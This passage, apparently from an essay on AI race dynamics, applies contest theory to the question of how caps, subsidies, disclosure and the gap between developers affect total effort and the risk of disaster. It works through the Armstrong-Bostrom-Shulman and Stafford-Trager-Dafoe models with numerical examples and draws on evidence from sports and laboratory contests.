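The effect of a cap also depends on the number of competitors. In *Bid Caps in Contests* (2016), Olszewski and Siegel find that in contests with many contestants and many prizes, a rigid cap always lowers total effort if each unit of effort costs the same as the last, but may raise it if costs climb steeply as effort grows. They explain that in a small contest the leader and the laggard face very different opponents, so a slight change in the cap can suddenly bring the laggard in. This jump doesn't occur in a large contest, where everyone faces nearly the same competition. Because there are few leading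 AI developers, the small contest is probably the better guide to their behavior.

Matějka, Onderstal and de Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that a lower cap can raise spending once the contestants' positions are known, but always lowers expected spending before then. A permanent limit that legislators adopt before they know who will lead is therefore less likely to backfire than one aimed at today's leader.

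The perverse effect has some experimental support. *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2016) tested caps and favorable tie-breaking rules in the laboratory. Both significantly reduced the discouragement of weaker contestants, and caps could also increase what the designer collected.

Perhaps the most important condition for AI is that equal compute gives equal chances. That is true in the example, where the leader's only advantage is cheaper compute. Suppose instead that both developers pay $3 billion per unit and the leader's better methods make each unit count three times. At any common limit the leader can still beat the laggard, so the limit holds back only the laggard. Solving this version shows that a cap of 0.5 halves total compute and raises the leader's chance of winning from 83% to 96%. *Politician Preferences and Caps on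 Political Lobbying* has a similar result for lobbyists whom a politician favors: a cap always helps the favorite, and once it binds, tightening it always lowers expected total contributions. A compute limit should therefore do more to slow a race if the leader's advantage is in its research than if it is in its budget. (A chip export limit that falls on one side only is a different tool, closer to raising one contestant's costs.)

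AI development also differs from lobbying because its danger may depend on the largest system that anyone builds, whereas a politician cares about the sum of the contributions. A cap directly limits the size of the largest system. In the original example without a cap, at least one developer uses more than 0.5 units 58% of the time, and one may use nearly 1. With a cap just under 0.5, neither developer can use that much, although total effort is 50% higher. If danger rises steeply with the size of a system, the cap could easily lower total risk while raising both total effort and dissipation.

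If the danger comes mainly from a careless laggard, the same cap looks much worse, because it triples the laggard's effort and gives it an even chance of winning. Only a cap below 0.17 units would reduce the laggard's average effort, and the laggard would still win half the time.

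## Whether uneven contests really reduce effort: exceptions and evidence

*Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) finds that only one of the common models of a one-off contest between two players fully matches the usual account of the discouragement effect, in which inequality leads both contestants to reduce their effort. In the others, inequality can raise total effort, or one contestant works harder while the other eases off. Economists nonetheless often treat the effect as settled. For example, a 2015 survey of laboratory contests by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, which Drugov and Ryvkin quote, presents it as a recognized result of contest theory.

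The discouragement effect holds exactly only in the lottery with a handicap and some close equivalents. Even there, it matters only when the contest is very uneven. Between otherwise identical developers, a handicap of 1.1 lowers total effort by about 0.2%, while a handicap of 3 lowers it by 25%.

### Equal compared with what?

Drugov and Ryvkin sort models by how effort changes when two equal contestants both become stronger. In the handicapped lottery, effort stays the same because only relative strength matters. In other models, effort changes, as it does when compute gets cheaper for everyone. In those models it is hard to isolate the effect of inequality, because changing one contestant's strength also changes the pair's overall strength.

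In the earlier lottery, whether inequality lowers total effort depends on which equal contest we use for comparison. With unit costs of $1 billion for the leader and $3 billion for the laggard, total effort is 0.75 units, which is the $3 billion prize divided by the sum of the two costs. If both developers instead paid the average unit cost of $2 billion, total effort would still be 0.75, so by this comparison inequality makes no difference. If both instead had the average effective value of 2 units, total effort would be 1.0, so by this comparison inequality lowers it by a quarter.

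Inequality can also raise effort in the same model. If both developers start out paying $2 billion, and one's cost then falls to $1 billion while the other's rises to $2.5 billion, the contest becomes less equal but total effort rises from 0.75 to 0.86. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that, for models like this one, there is always some way of holding average strength constant under which inequality lowers effort and another under which it raises it. We therefore can't infer much about total effort from a claim that a policy "widened the gap" between AI developers until we know whose costs changed and by how much.

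### An even contest that speeds up when biased

A cleaner counterexample comes from *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016), which shows that arbitrarily favoring one of two identical contestants can increase total effort. The version below gives luck a larger role than the paper does, so that both contestants expect to profit.

Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's result is its effort plus luck, and the better result wins. The difference between their luck is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. A government counts the first developer's effort at 1 + β times its true size and the second's at 1 − β times, so the first developer wins with probability

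p = 1/2 + [(1 + β)·x1 − (1 − β)·x2]/2

An effort of x costs (2/3)·x^(3/2), which means that a little more effort costs √x per unit. Each developer stops where that cost equals the gain in its chance of winning:

√x1 = (1 + β)/2  and  √x2 = (1 − β)/2

Squaring both and adding them gives

total effort = (1 + β²)/2

Without a bias, each developer uses 0.25 units, for a total of 0.5. With β = 0.5, the favored developer uses 0.56 and the other 0.06, so the total rises to about 0.63. The favored developer wins 91% of the time, and rent dissipation rises from 17% to 29%. In the lottery, odds this lopsided would have sharply reduced both the total and rent dissipation.

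The result depends partly on luck. Because every difference in luck is equally likely, a little extra effort is as likely to decide a lopsided contest as a close one. So neither developer needs to consider how hard the other is working, whereas in the lottery it would.

The effect of bias on total effort also depends on the cost curve. In this example, the bias makes effort 50% more rewarding for one developer and 50% less rewarding for the other. The cost of an additional unit rises more and more slowly, so the favored developer adds 0.31 units while its rival cuts only 0.19. If that cost rose in proportion to effort, a small bias would leave the total unchanged, and if it rose faster than that, the bias would lower the total. A developer that runs into shortages of chips or electricity as it expands probably faces this last kind of cost curve, at least in the short run, so the discouragement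 effect is more plausible there.

With other kinds of luck, an uneven contest can produce more effort than an even one, even when costs are steep. Suppose the government gives one developer a head start instead, and luck again adds to effort. If small differences in luck are the most common, an even contest produces the most effort. But suppose exactly one developer will make a major discovery, and nobody knows which. Their luck will then differ by a lot, so an even contest will seldom be close. If the head start is worth about as much as the discovery, the contest is close whenever the other developer makes the discovery, and both have more reason to work. Drugov and Ryvkin show that the right head start raises effort for any cost curve if the distribution of luck has a dip in the middle.

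Even the lottery has an exception when a government knows that one of two developers has much lower costs but can't tell which. Favoring one at random then raises expected total effort if their costs differ by a factor of more than about 3.7. With a fivefold difference, the best policy counts the chosen developer's effort about 3.4 times and raises expected total effort by 6%. If the government chooses the weaker developer, the contest becomes nearly even and effort rises sharply. If it chooses the stronger one, effort falls by less, because the contest was already lopsided.

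### Three or more developers

Ryvkin (2013), in *Heterogeneity of Players and Aggregate Effort in Contests*, reaches a similar conclusion about cost curves. Spreading the contestants' abilities further apart while keeping the average the same raises total effort if effort costs are not too steep and lowers it if they are steep enough. The method assumes that the contestants differ only slightly, so the result applies better to a closely matched field than to one with a leader far ahead.

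With three or more contestants, leveling is no longer the best way to get effort even in the lottery. Fu and Wu (2020), in *On the optimal design of biased contests*, use a trick that makes this easy to see. When a designer can handicap everyone, each contestant's effort in the lottery depends only on its effective value v and its chance of winning p:

x = p·(1 − p)·v

The designer can therefore choose the odds first and then look for handicaps that produce them. With two contestants, p·(1 − p) is the same for both, so even odds always produce the most effort, but with three contestants they don't always.

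Take a leader with an effective value of 3 and two laggards with effective values of 1. Without handicaps, the leader wins 71% of the time and total effort is 0.86. Making all three equally likely to win raises total effort to 1.11, but it peaks at 1.14, when the leader wins 43% of the time and each laggard wins 29%. The leader's effort responds more to its chance of winning because it values the prize more, so a designer who wants to maximize total effort gives the leader better odds than either laggard.

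Fu and Wu report that Franke and co-authors (2013) had already found a numerical example of this kind, in which the best handicaps favor the weaker contestants but leave the stronger ones more likely to win. Fu and Wu also extend a result from that paper: a designer who wants to maximize total effort always does better with at least three active contestants than with two. With three or more, no contestant should win more than half the time.

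The best handicaps can even favor the leader when luck matters a lot. In the example with values of 3, 1 and 1, this happens when the exponent r, which measures how decisive effort is, falls below about 0.32. At r = 0.2, the leader wins only 39% of the time without help, but total effort is highest when the leader wins 43% of the time. The contest is already too level, so the designer would multiply the leader's score by about 1.16. In Fu and Wu's own example, with ten contestants, the weakest gets the most help when r = 1, the seventh-strongest when r = 0.9, and the strongest when r = 0.4.

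A designer might also care only about the winner's effort, perhaps because only the best model gets used. Fu and Wu find that the best design then keeps only the two strongest contestants active and lets the stronger one win more often. With effective values of 3 and 1, the stronger contestant should win about 61% of the time.

An AI funder can seldom set handicaps for a whole industry, and is more likely to subsidize one developer. With three developers, the other two may respond in opposite ways. Suppose a funder halves the costs of one of the two laggards in the example, which raises its effective value from 1 to 2. In the lottery, the leader's effort rises from 0.61 to 0.72 and the subsidized laggard's from 0.12 to 0.48, while the other laggard drops out. Total effort rises from 0.86 to 1.20. If the funder was worried about a careless leader, the subsidy has backfired by increasing the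 leader's effort, but if it was worried about the other laggard, the subsidy has removed the problem. This second outcome can't occur in a two-player contest, because the laggard's only rival is the leader.

### Golfers and other athletes

The theory leaves the sign of the effect open, so evidence about real contestants matters. The best-known study is Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011), on professional golfers competing against Tiger Woods. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, explain that Brown used Woods's absences from elite tournaments to estimate the effect of his presence, and found that a superstar can make the other players perform worse. They add that the harm appeared only when the difference in ability was large enough, roughly as the lottery would predict.

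Connolly and Rendleman later reanalyzed the golf evidence and disputed the finding. Any such comparison has to separate the star's effect on scores from the effect of the tournaments he enters. If he prefers difficult courses, for example, everyone's scores will be worse when he plays, even if nobody is trying less hard. Unexpected absences help, but there may be few of them.

Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list one study that found strong rivals had a similar negative effect in chess, and others that found a positive effect in sprinting, track and field, and swimming. It would be unwise to base a view of AI companies on the golf result alone.

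### Evidence from darts

Brox and Goller's own evidence comes from professional darts, which has some advantages over golf. The draw largely determines who plays whom, each match has only two players, and neither can interfere with the other's throws. The data cover 4,776 matches and more than 400 players between 2010 and 2020. Brox and Goller measured performance by the average score per three darts early in each leg (one race to 501 points), before players have to make tactical choices. They measured ability by the same kind of average over the previous two years.

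The weaker player did worse as the gap in ability grew. When the ratio of the two players' abilities rose by one standard deviation, or about 5 percentage points, the weaker player's average fell by about 0.75 points. For comparison, the stronger player in a match typically averaged about 5 points more than the weaker one. The stronger player didn't relax as the gap grew, and their average rose by about 0.25 points, with most of the gain coming from the very best players.

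Unequal ability had a slightly negative but not statistically significant effect on the two players' combined performance. In the first half of matches the effect was close to zero, because the stronger player's gain offset the weaker player's loss. Inequality clearly lowered combined performance only in the second half. By then the weaker player may often have been well behind, so the effect of unequal ability is hard to separate from the effect of the score.

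Darts also has a natural experiment in helping the weaker side. The player who throws first has an advantage, because they sometimes get one more turn than their opponent and never get fewer. Each player throws one dart at the center of the board to decide who goes first. Better players are more likely to win this throw, so Brox and Goller adjusted for ability, ranking and experience.

| | Effect when the weaker player throws first |
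|---|---|
| Stronger player's chance of winning | 7.5 percentage points lower |
| Weaker player's average score | 0.69 points higher |
| Stronger player's average score | 0.23 points lower (not significant) |
| Average of both players | 0.28 points higher (not significant) |

So the help raised the weaker player's performance by nearly as much as a one-standard-deviation gap in ability had lowered it, and it worked best in the more unequal matches. The stronger player's performance showed no clear loss, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.3, so a loss as large as the weaker player's gain is possible.

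This seems to contradict the lottery, in which a small head start leads the laggard to do less work. But throwing first is more like a handicap than a head start, which adds a fixed amount to the score, because an extra turn doesn't help a player who throws badly. The result therefore supports help that benefits the recipient only if they keep working. It is much less informative about giving a laggard a finished model.

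Darts scores are also an imperfect measure of effort. Brox and Goller suggest that stronger players may choke under the pressure of a close match, or may try harder against a weak opponent because they would regret losing to one. Choking has little to do with effort, since a player trying as hard as possible can still miss. Deciding how many chips to buy is also unlike throwing a dart, so the favorite's better scores in uneven matches are weak evidence that a dominant AI developer would spend more.

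### Evidence from the laboratory

Participants in laboratory contests usually buy effort with money, so the experimenter can observe it directly. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* tests the handicapped lottery, where theory predicts that both sides should cut back equally as the gap in ability widens. Participants spent less against a stronger opponent, but they spent about as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal. This agrees with the darts evidence that inequality discourages the weaker side, and again does not support the idea that the stronger side relaxes.

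The response to leveling is less consistent. According to Brox and Goller's description of the published version, the stronger bidder in the experiment with caps and tie-breaking rules became less aggressive, which offset the benefit of encouraging the weaker one. They also cite Franke's study of amateur golf, in which players performed better under handicap rules that accounted for differences in ability. Helping the weaker side seems to encourage it fairly reliably, but the effect on the stronger side varies by setting.

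People in these experiments also tend to spend more than theory predicts, as Dechenaux and colleagues report in their survey. Experimenters have suggested that participants enjoy winning, care about beating others, or make mistakes. Overspending weakens predictions that a contestant will drop out, including the one above that a subsidy for one laggard would drive out the other. Someone who enjoys competing may stay in a contest that a profit-maximizer would leave. Overspending doesn't by itself show whether effort rises or falls when a contest becomes less equal.

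More effort also doesn't always produce more useful output. Brox and Goller cite a study by Gross (2020) of commercial logo competitions, in which some competition made designers more creative but very intense competition made them less so. If AI research works similarly, a closer race could increase spending without speeding up progress proportionately.

### A handful of developers and many rounds

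Most of the theory so far treats a contest as a single event, but AI developers release one model after another. Falling behind in an early round can then discourage a developer even if all of them started out equal. Drugov and Ryvkin describe contests in which the prize goes to whoever first wins a certain number of rounds. Another win brings the leader closer to the prize, while a follower that wins may only draw level and have to keep competing. If each round is an all-pay auction with no prize of its own, the follower gives up as soon as it falls behind.

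AI developers are unlikely to give up so easily, because each generation of models can bring in revenue even if a rival wins the next one. A follower may also try hardest when it is about to lose. Drugov and Ryvkin cite work by Gelder showing that such a "last stand" can occur if losing carries its own penalty and contestants care less about later payoffs than immediate ones. A developer with high enmity, which would hate to see its rival win, fits the first condition well.

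With only a handful of developers, it is reasonable to expect the discouragement effect in a laggard that is far behind, but not in the leader. A funder who widens a careful leader's advantage can expect some distant rivals to spend less, particularly if their costs rise steeply, but shouldn't count on the leader slowing down too. When the developers are close together, discouragement from small changes in the gap will probably have little effect on total effort. Cheaper compute may matter much more, because it lets the recipient buy more.

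## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race: a narrower lead means less safety

In the contests so far, developers choose how much to spend but not how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team's strength is fixed, and the team chooses only how much safety to give up for speed. The paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, and many later models of AI races build on it. When the teams know one another's strength, helping the laggard makes a disaster more likely, unless the help puts it well ahead of the leader.

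### Paying for speed with safety

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity.

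One unit of capability therefore helps a team as much as dropping all its precautions. As in the all-pay auction, a tiny advantage decides the race. But a losing team loses nothing by having cut its precautions, because only the winner's AI can do harm. This lets the teams make fixed choices instead of randomizing.

### How the lead sets the leader's safety

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)·s. It prefers to stay behind as long as

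s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)·s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. For smaller leads,

disaster risk = 1 − Δ/e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70%. The table shows how help for either team changes this.

| Change | New lead | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
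| Laggard gains 0.2 | 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| Laggard gains 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Laggard gains 0.8 | 0.5, order reversed | 50% | 0% |
| Leader gains 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

Helping the laggard raises risk until the teams are level. Further help lowers it, but risk ends up below its starting level only if the laggard gains more than 0.6, twice the original lead. A funder who can't provide that much help would do better to help the leader or neither team.

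Lower enmity (e) makes the race safer, but it also makes changes in the lead matter more. When the laggard narrows the lead by 0.2, the leader gives up 0.2 of its safety if e = 1 and 0.4 if e = 0.5. When the laggard minds losing less, it is less tempted to overtake, so each unit of lead lets the leader keep more safety, and the leader gives up more safety when it loses that unit.

The gift can even hurt the laggard. With e = 0.5, gaining 0.2 of capability lowers the laggard's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.1, because the leader still wins but takes much less care. If the funder had helped the leader instead, the laggard's payoff would have risen to 0.5.

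A funder could also reduce enmity without changing the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every team to donate part of its profits if it wins. If the pledge covers half the profits and every team values the donations as highly as winning, enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With a lead of 0.3, risk then falls from 70% to 40%, as much as if the leader had gained another 0.3 of capability. If the teams value the donations only 60% as highly as winning, risk falls to 52%.

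### Help that rivals cannot see

The leader reacts to the laggard's gift only because it knows about it. In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, but knows only that each rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. With n teams, a team of capability x chooses

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful because they would probably win anyway, and cutting corners would mostly add danger to a victory they already expect.

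Suppose two teams race with μ = 2 and e = 1, so each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.5. The leader wins with a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If a funder secretly adds 0.2 to the laggard's capability, the laggard's safety level rises from 0.25 to 0.35, but it still loses. The leader's safety level doesn't change, so the risk stays at 60%. If the funder secretly adds 0.8 instead, the laggard wins with a safety level of 0.65, and the risk falls to 35%.

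A secret gift therefore never raises risk in this case, since it makes the recipient more careful and nobody else reacts. This holds only if rivals don't suspect the gift. If they expect governments to fund their competitors in secret, they may cut corners even if no grant was made. Large public grants are also hard to hide, and Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to make agreements.

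In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capability. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth s·e. The cut also adds ε of danger in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(en)

again up to a maximum of 1. Every team makes the same choice, so a gift can change who wins without changing the risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is a much less natural description of companies that now release new models every few months and compare them on the same tests.

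### When disclosing capabilities helps

These cases led Armstrong and colleagues to warn of a "curse of too much information". The table gives the average risk with two teams, before anyone knows their capabilities.

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, but public information is riskier than private information only in the first row. Under private information, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, the winner takes big risks whenever the top two teams are close. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak shrinks faster than the chance that the top two are close, so private information becomes the safer of the two.

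For any pair of teams, as long as neither formula gives complete safety, moving from private to public information lowers risk if the laggard has less than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability. This threshold is half when e = 1 and two-thirds when e = 0.5. With e = 1, if the leader has 0.8 and the laggard only 0.1, disclosure cuts risk from 60% to 30%, because the leader learns that its lead is large enough for it to be careful. A funder should worry much more about a laggard that is close behind, since the leader would then learn from disclosure that it has to rush.

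The case for secrecy also depends on the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With scores k1 and k2, the chance that the first of two states wins is

e^(m·k1)/(e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2))

where e is here the base of natural logarithms, and m measures how decisive the score is. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the original one. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private only when m is above about 6. When luck matters more, cutting corners buys less, and closely matched states that can see each other restore their precautions fastest.

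Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force, and the United States hurried to build its own because it believed it was far behind. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets 4, so credible disclosure might have prevented the rush. Sputnik was a real and very public achievement by a close rival, and the United States sped up its satellite program and launched a satellite four months later. These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they are better evidence of how much the two sides hurried than of how much safety they gave up.

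Disclosure has another use if developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each slow down or speed up at any moment. For a middle range of risks, slowing down together is stable only if each firm would find out soon enough that the other had sped up. Revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance to an outside evaluator, can therefore help. However, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. In these models, firms need to see whether a rival is still racing or has slowed down. A developer could in principle report this without revealing how far ahead or behind it is, though it may be difficult to do so convincingly.

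### More teams

With public information, risk depends only on the gap between the top two teams. Adding teams narrows that gap on average, so with e = 1 and μ = 1, average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. But a new team that comes third doesn't change the risk, and one that enters far ahead of everyone lowers it. With no information, the same increase in teams raises average risk from 50% to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety.

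Private information can reverse this when capability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers average risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak. Under public information the same change raises it from 12% to 27%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to change their number. (Newer work also looks at how the number of developers affects their resources: Gan reports a 2026 finding that fragmentation shifts them toward speed.)

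### How much depends on the assumptions

Luck weakens the main result but doesn't reverse it, at least in the running example. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues with public information, e = 1 and m = 5, a score advantage of 0.3 wins 82% of the time. Solving this version for a lead of 0.3 gives a disaster risk of 55%. The risk rises to 59% if the laggard gains 0.2 and falls to 47% if the leader gains 0.2. A dead heat produces a risk of 60%, compared with certain disaster in the original model, so I trust the direction of the original result much more than its size.

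**The model assumes that only the winner can cause harm.** Armstrong and colleagues argue that a team whose AI causes a disaster first has, in effect, won. That is reasonable for a single sudden breakthrough but less convincing if several developers run dangerous systems at once. The laggard in their model plans for a safety level of (1 − e)·Δ/e, which is lower than the leader's and harmless only because the laggard loses. With e = 0.5 and a lead of Δ = 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.3. If half of the danger came from the loser, risk would be 55% instead of 40%, even if neither team changed its plans. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both teams would probably cut their precautions further, because each would bear less of the harm from its own carelessness.

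**The model assumes that all teams value safety alike.** The leader is careful because it is ahead, and any other team with the same lead would be equally careful. If the teams differ in enmity, the leader's safety level, Δ/e, depends on the laggard's enmity, because the leader only has to consider what would tempt the laggard to overtake. A leader with enmity of 1 that is 0.3 ahead of a laggard with enmity of 0.3 can be completely safe. If a funder raises the laggard's capability by 0.6, the laggard takes a 0.3 lead and the risk rises from zero to 70%, because the more hostile team is now behind.

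That strange result shows that the model leaves out teams that would keep some precautions even if it meant losing the lead. A funder who backs a safety-focused developer usually expects this of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, let states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. In their model, a state that cares less takes fewer precautions, and its more careful rival responds by dropping some of its own.

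**Teams in the model get their capability at no cost and cannot buy more**, so a gift of capability works like a head start. In the all-pay auction, the leader matched a small head start for the laggard with an equal amount of extra effort. Here, when e = 1, it gives up an equal amount of safety. A leader that could buy more compute might protect part of its lead that way and give up less safety, as the leader did in the earlier lottery when a subsidy halved the laggard's costs. The model therefore probably exaggerates the harm from helping a laggard when the leader has money to spare, and is a better guide when chips or time are short.

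With public information and no luck, the leader always wins, so the laggard can't win by taking more risk, and all of the danger comes from the precautions the leader drops. In the version with luck, a laggard that starts 0.3 behind wins 38% of the time, with a safety level of 0.32 compared with the leader's 0.53.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* goes further by considering a case where the leading country pauses while the laggard races. A country that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and one that pauses has none. Suppose the winner takes everything, luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. With a capability gap of 0.2, only the laggard races, and total risk is about 6%. If someone helps the laggard narrow the gap to 0.1, the leader starts racing too, and total risk rises to 15%.

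At exact parity, however, a mutual pause becomes stable in this example, although a mutual race is stable too. Leveling the field completely could then remove the danger if the two countries trusted each other enough to stop. In the original model, by contrast, a tie means certain disaster. The case for helping a laggard also changes if the laggard is already cutting corners because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this behavior in a capable laggard facing a bitter rival.

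## The Stafford, Trager and Dafoe race: a capable laggard cuts corners

A race can also become safer when the laggard catches up. In the Armstrong race, a narrower lead always makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe from November 2022, finds instead that the effect of a close race depends on how hostile and how capable the laggard is. In this model, a laggard can try to win at any time by using technology it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can get the same performance with less danger.

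### Deploy fully, deploy partially or wait

Two states compete for a military or political advantage, which goes to the first to deploy a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α. Neither state can speed this up by spending more.

In each period, a state can wait or deploy fully, using the most powerful version its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can also deploy partially, using a weaker version that it understands better. President Eisenhower faced a similar choice between performance and safety when he gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion. This allowed a faster response, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

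Below level 3, full deployment causes a disaster with probability δ0, and partial deployment with a smaller probability δ1. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, with probability σ1 for technology of level-1 power and a smaller probability σ2 for technology of level-2 power, and the race then continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger.

If both states deploy, the one with the more powerful version goes first, or a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. A victory ends the race before the other state can cause a disaster, so a leader that expects its rival to be reckless has an extra reason to deploy early. Each state's utility is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the states.

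### Why the laggard gambles

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will take the risk. Suppose that a state at level 1 has one chance to deploy and will otherwise lose for certain. Waiting costs it e. If it deploys, it causes a disaster with probability δ0, fails harmlessly and loses with probability σ1, and otherwise wins. Its expected cost is then δ0 + σ1·e, so gambling is better when

e·(1 − σ1) > δ0

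The term 1 − σ1 is the chance that one attempt with the laggard's present technology ends the race, by victory or by disaster. If δ0 = 0.11 and 1 − σ1 = 0.14, an attempt causes a disaster 11% of the time and wins only 3% of the time. A laggard with e = 0.9 still gambles, because that lowers its expected disutility from 0.90 to 0.884. Losing the race is almost as bad for it as a disaster, so the 3% chance of winning outweighs the 11% chance of disaster. With e = 0.6, gambling would raise its expected disutility from 0.60 to 0.626, so it waits.

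In the full model, the laggard can try again and may learn more in the meantime. But with the other settings from the draft's example (δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01), it still starts to gamble when e exceeds about 0.79, the same cutoff as in the simplified calculation.

### No risk, a riskier tie or a riskier gap

The draft's Proposition 2 compares total risk in a gap, where the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with total risk in a tie at level 2. The result depends on e(1 − σ1) and a threshold τ:

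- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, there is no risk in either case, because both states wait until one of them masters the technology.
- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than τ, the tie is riskier.
- If it is above τ, the gap is riskier.

The lower threshold comes from the choice facing tied states. If both wait, each loses half the time, so its expected loss is e/2. A partial deployment ends the race with probability 1 − σ1 and causes a disaster with probability δ1, so it is worth trying only if e(1 − σ1)/2 exceeds δ1. The laggard in the gap starts to gamble at the upper threshold, τ.

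Solving the model with the settings above gives these total risks:

| Enmity | e(1 − σ1) | Risk in the gap | Risk in the tie | What happens in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 0% | 0% | Both wait |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | 3.4% | 6.8% | Both wait, but would deploy partially if tied |
| 0.60 | 0.084 | 6.73% | 6.76% | Leader deploys partially, laggard waits |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | 40.7% | 6.8% | Leader deploys partially, laggard gambles |

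When the laggard gambles, the gap is six times as risky as the tie. With e = 0.6, the tie is riskier, but by only 0.03 percentage points. This difference is small because the leader keeps deploying the weaker version until something happens, and a second state doing the same mostly makes the race end sooner.

Proposition 2 holds if δ1 is low enough, δ0 is in an intermediate range, and α is either low enough or high enough. The full-deployment risk δ0 has to be low enough that a desperate laggard will accept it but high enough that tied states prefer the safer version. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The draft proves that when the laggard is desperate and capable, a gap is also riskier if δ1 is so high that tied states don't deploy at all, and it finds numerically that the same is true for a wide range of other values.

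All of these results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium. They could settle on a more dangerous one, particularly when each will hold back only if it expects the other to.

### Which state to help

An outsider can make the race with e = 0.9 safer by helping either side. Bringing the laggard up to level 2 at once lowers total risk from 41% to 7%. Bringing the leader up to level 3 lowers it to zero, because the leader then wins immediately with technology it has mastered.

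However, the help has to arrive before the laggard gambles. In this example, the gap race has a 26% chance of ending in each period, while the laggard has only a 1% chance of learning enough to catch up. Doubling that 1% would lower total risk only from 40.7% to 39.9%. A research grant that takes years to produce results could easily come too late.

Help can also make a hopeless laggard dangerous. If 1 − σ1 is 0.12 instead of 0.14, a gamble by the laggard would win only 1% of the time. The laggard then waits even with e = 0.9, and total risk is 7.8%. Better level-1 technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning to 3% also raises total risk to 41%. It makes the leader's weaker version more effective too, but the increase in risk comes from the laggard's decision to gamble. In this model, help is most dangerous when it leaves the laggard behind but makes gambling worthwhile.

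The case for pushing the leader further ahead relies on level 3 being completely safe, which makes it weaker than the case for helping a desperate laggard catch up. In an extension of the model where full deployment at level 3 is as dangerous as at the other levels, a large gap is riskier than either a small gap or a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. In the model, the laggard's chance of success with a given technology doesn't depend on how far ahead the leader is, so a longer lead doesn't make the laggard give up. A real leader might discourage a laggard through a different mechanism, by making its technology obsolete.

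Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against a general policy of aiding one side. They suggest that outsiders might do better to build institutions that create trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both states from deploying a particularly risky technology. Lower enmity never raises total risk in their model. In the example, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers total risk to 6.7%, about as much as bringing the laggard level with the leader does.

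The number of rivals also affects which gap is dangerous. With three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low or the laggards are weak. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and the laggards are capable. Between these cases, having two leaders and one laggard can be safest. An AI funder who helps one of several laggards catch up with the leader may therefore leave another laggard still willing to cut corners.

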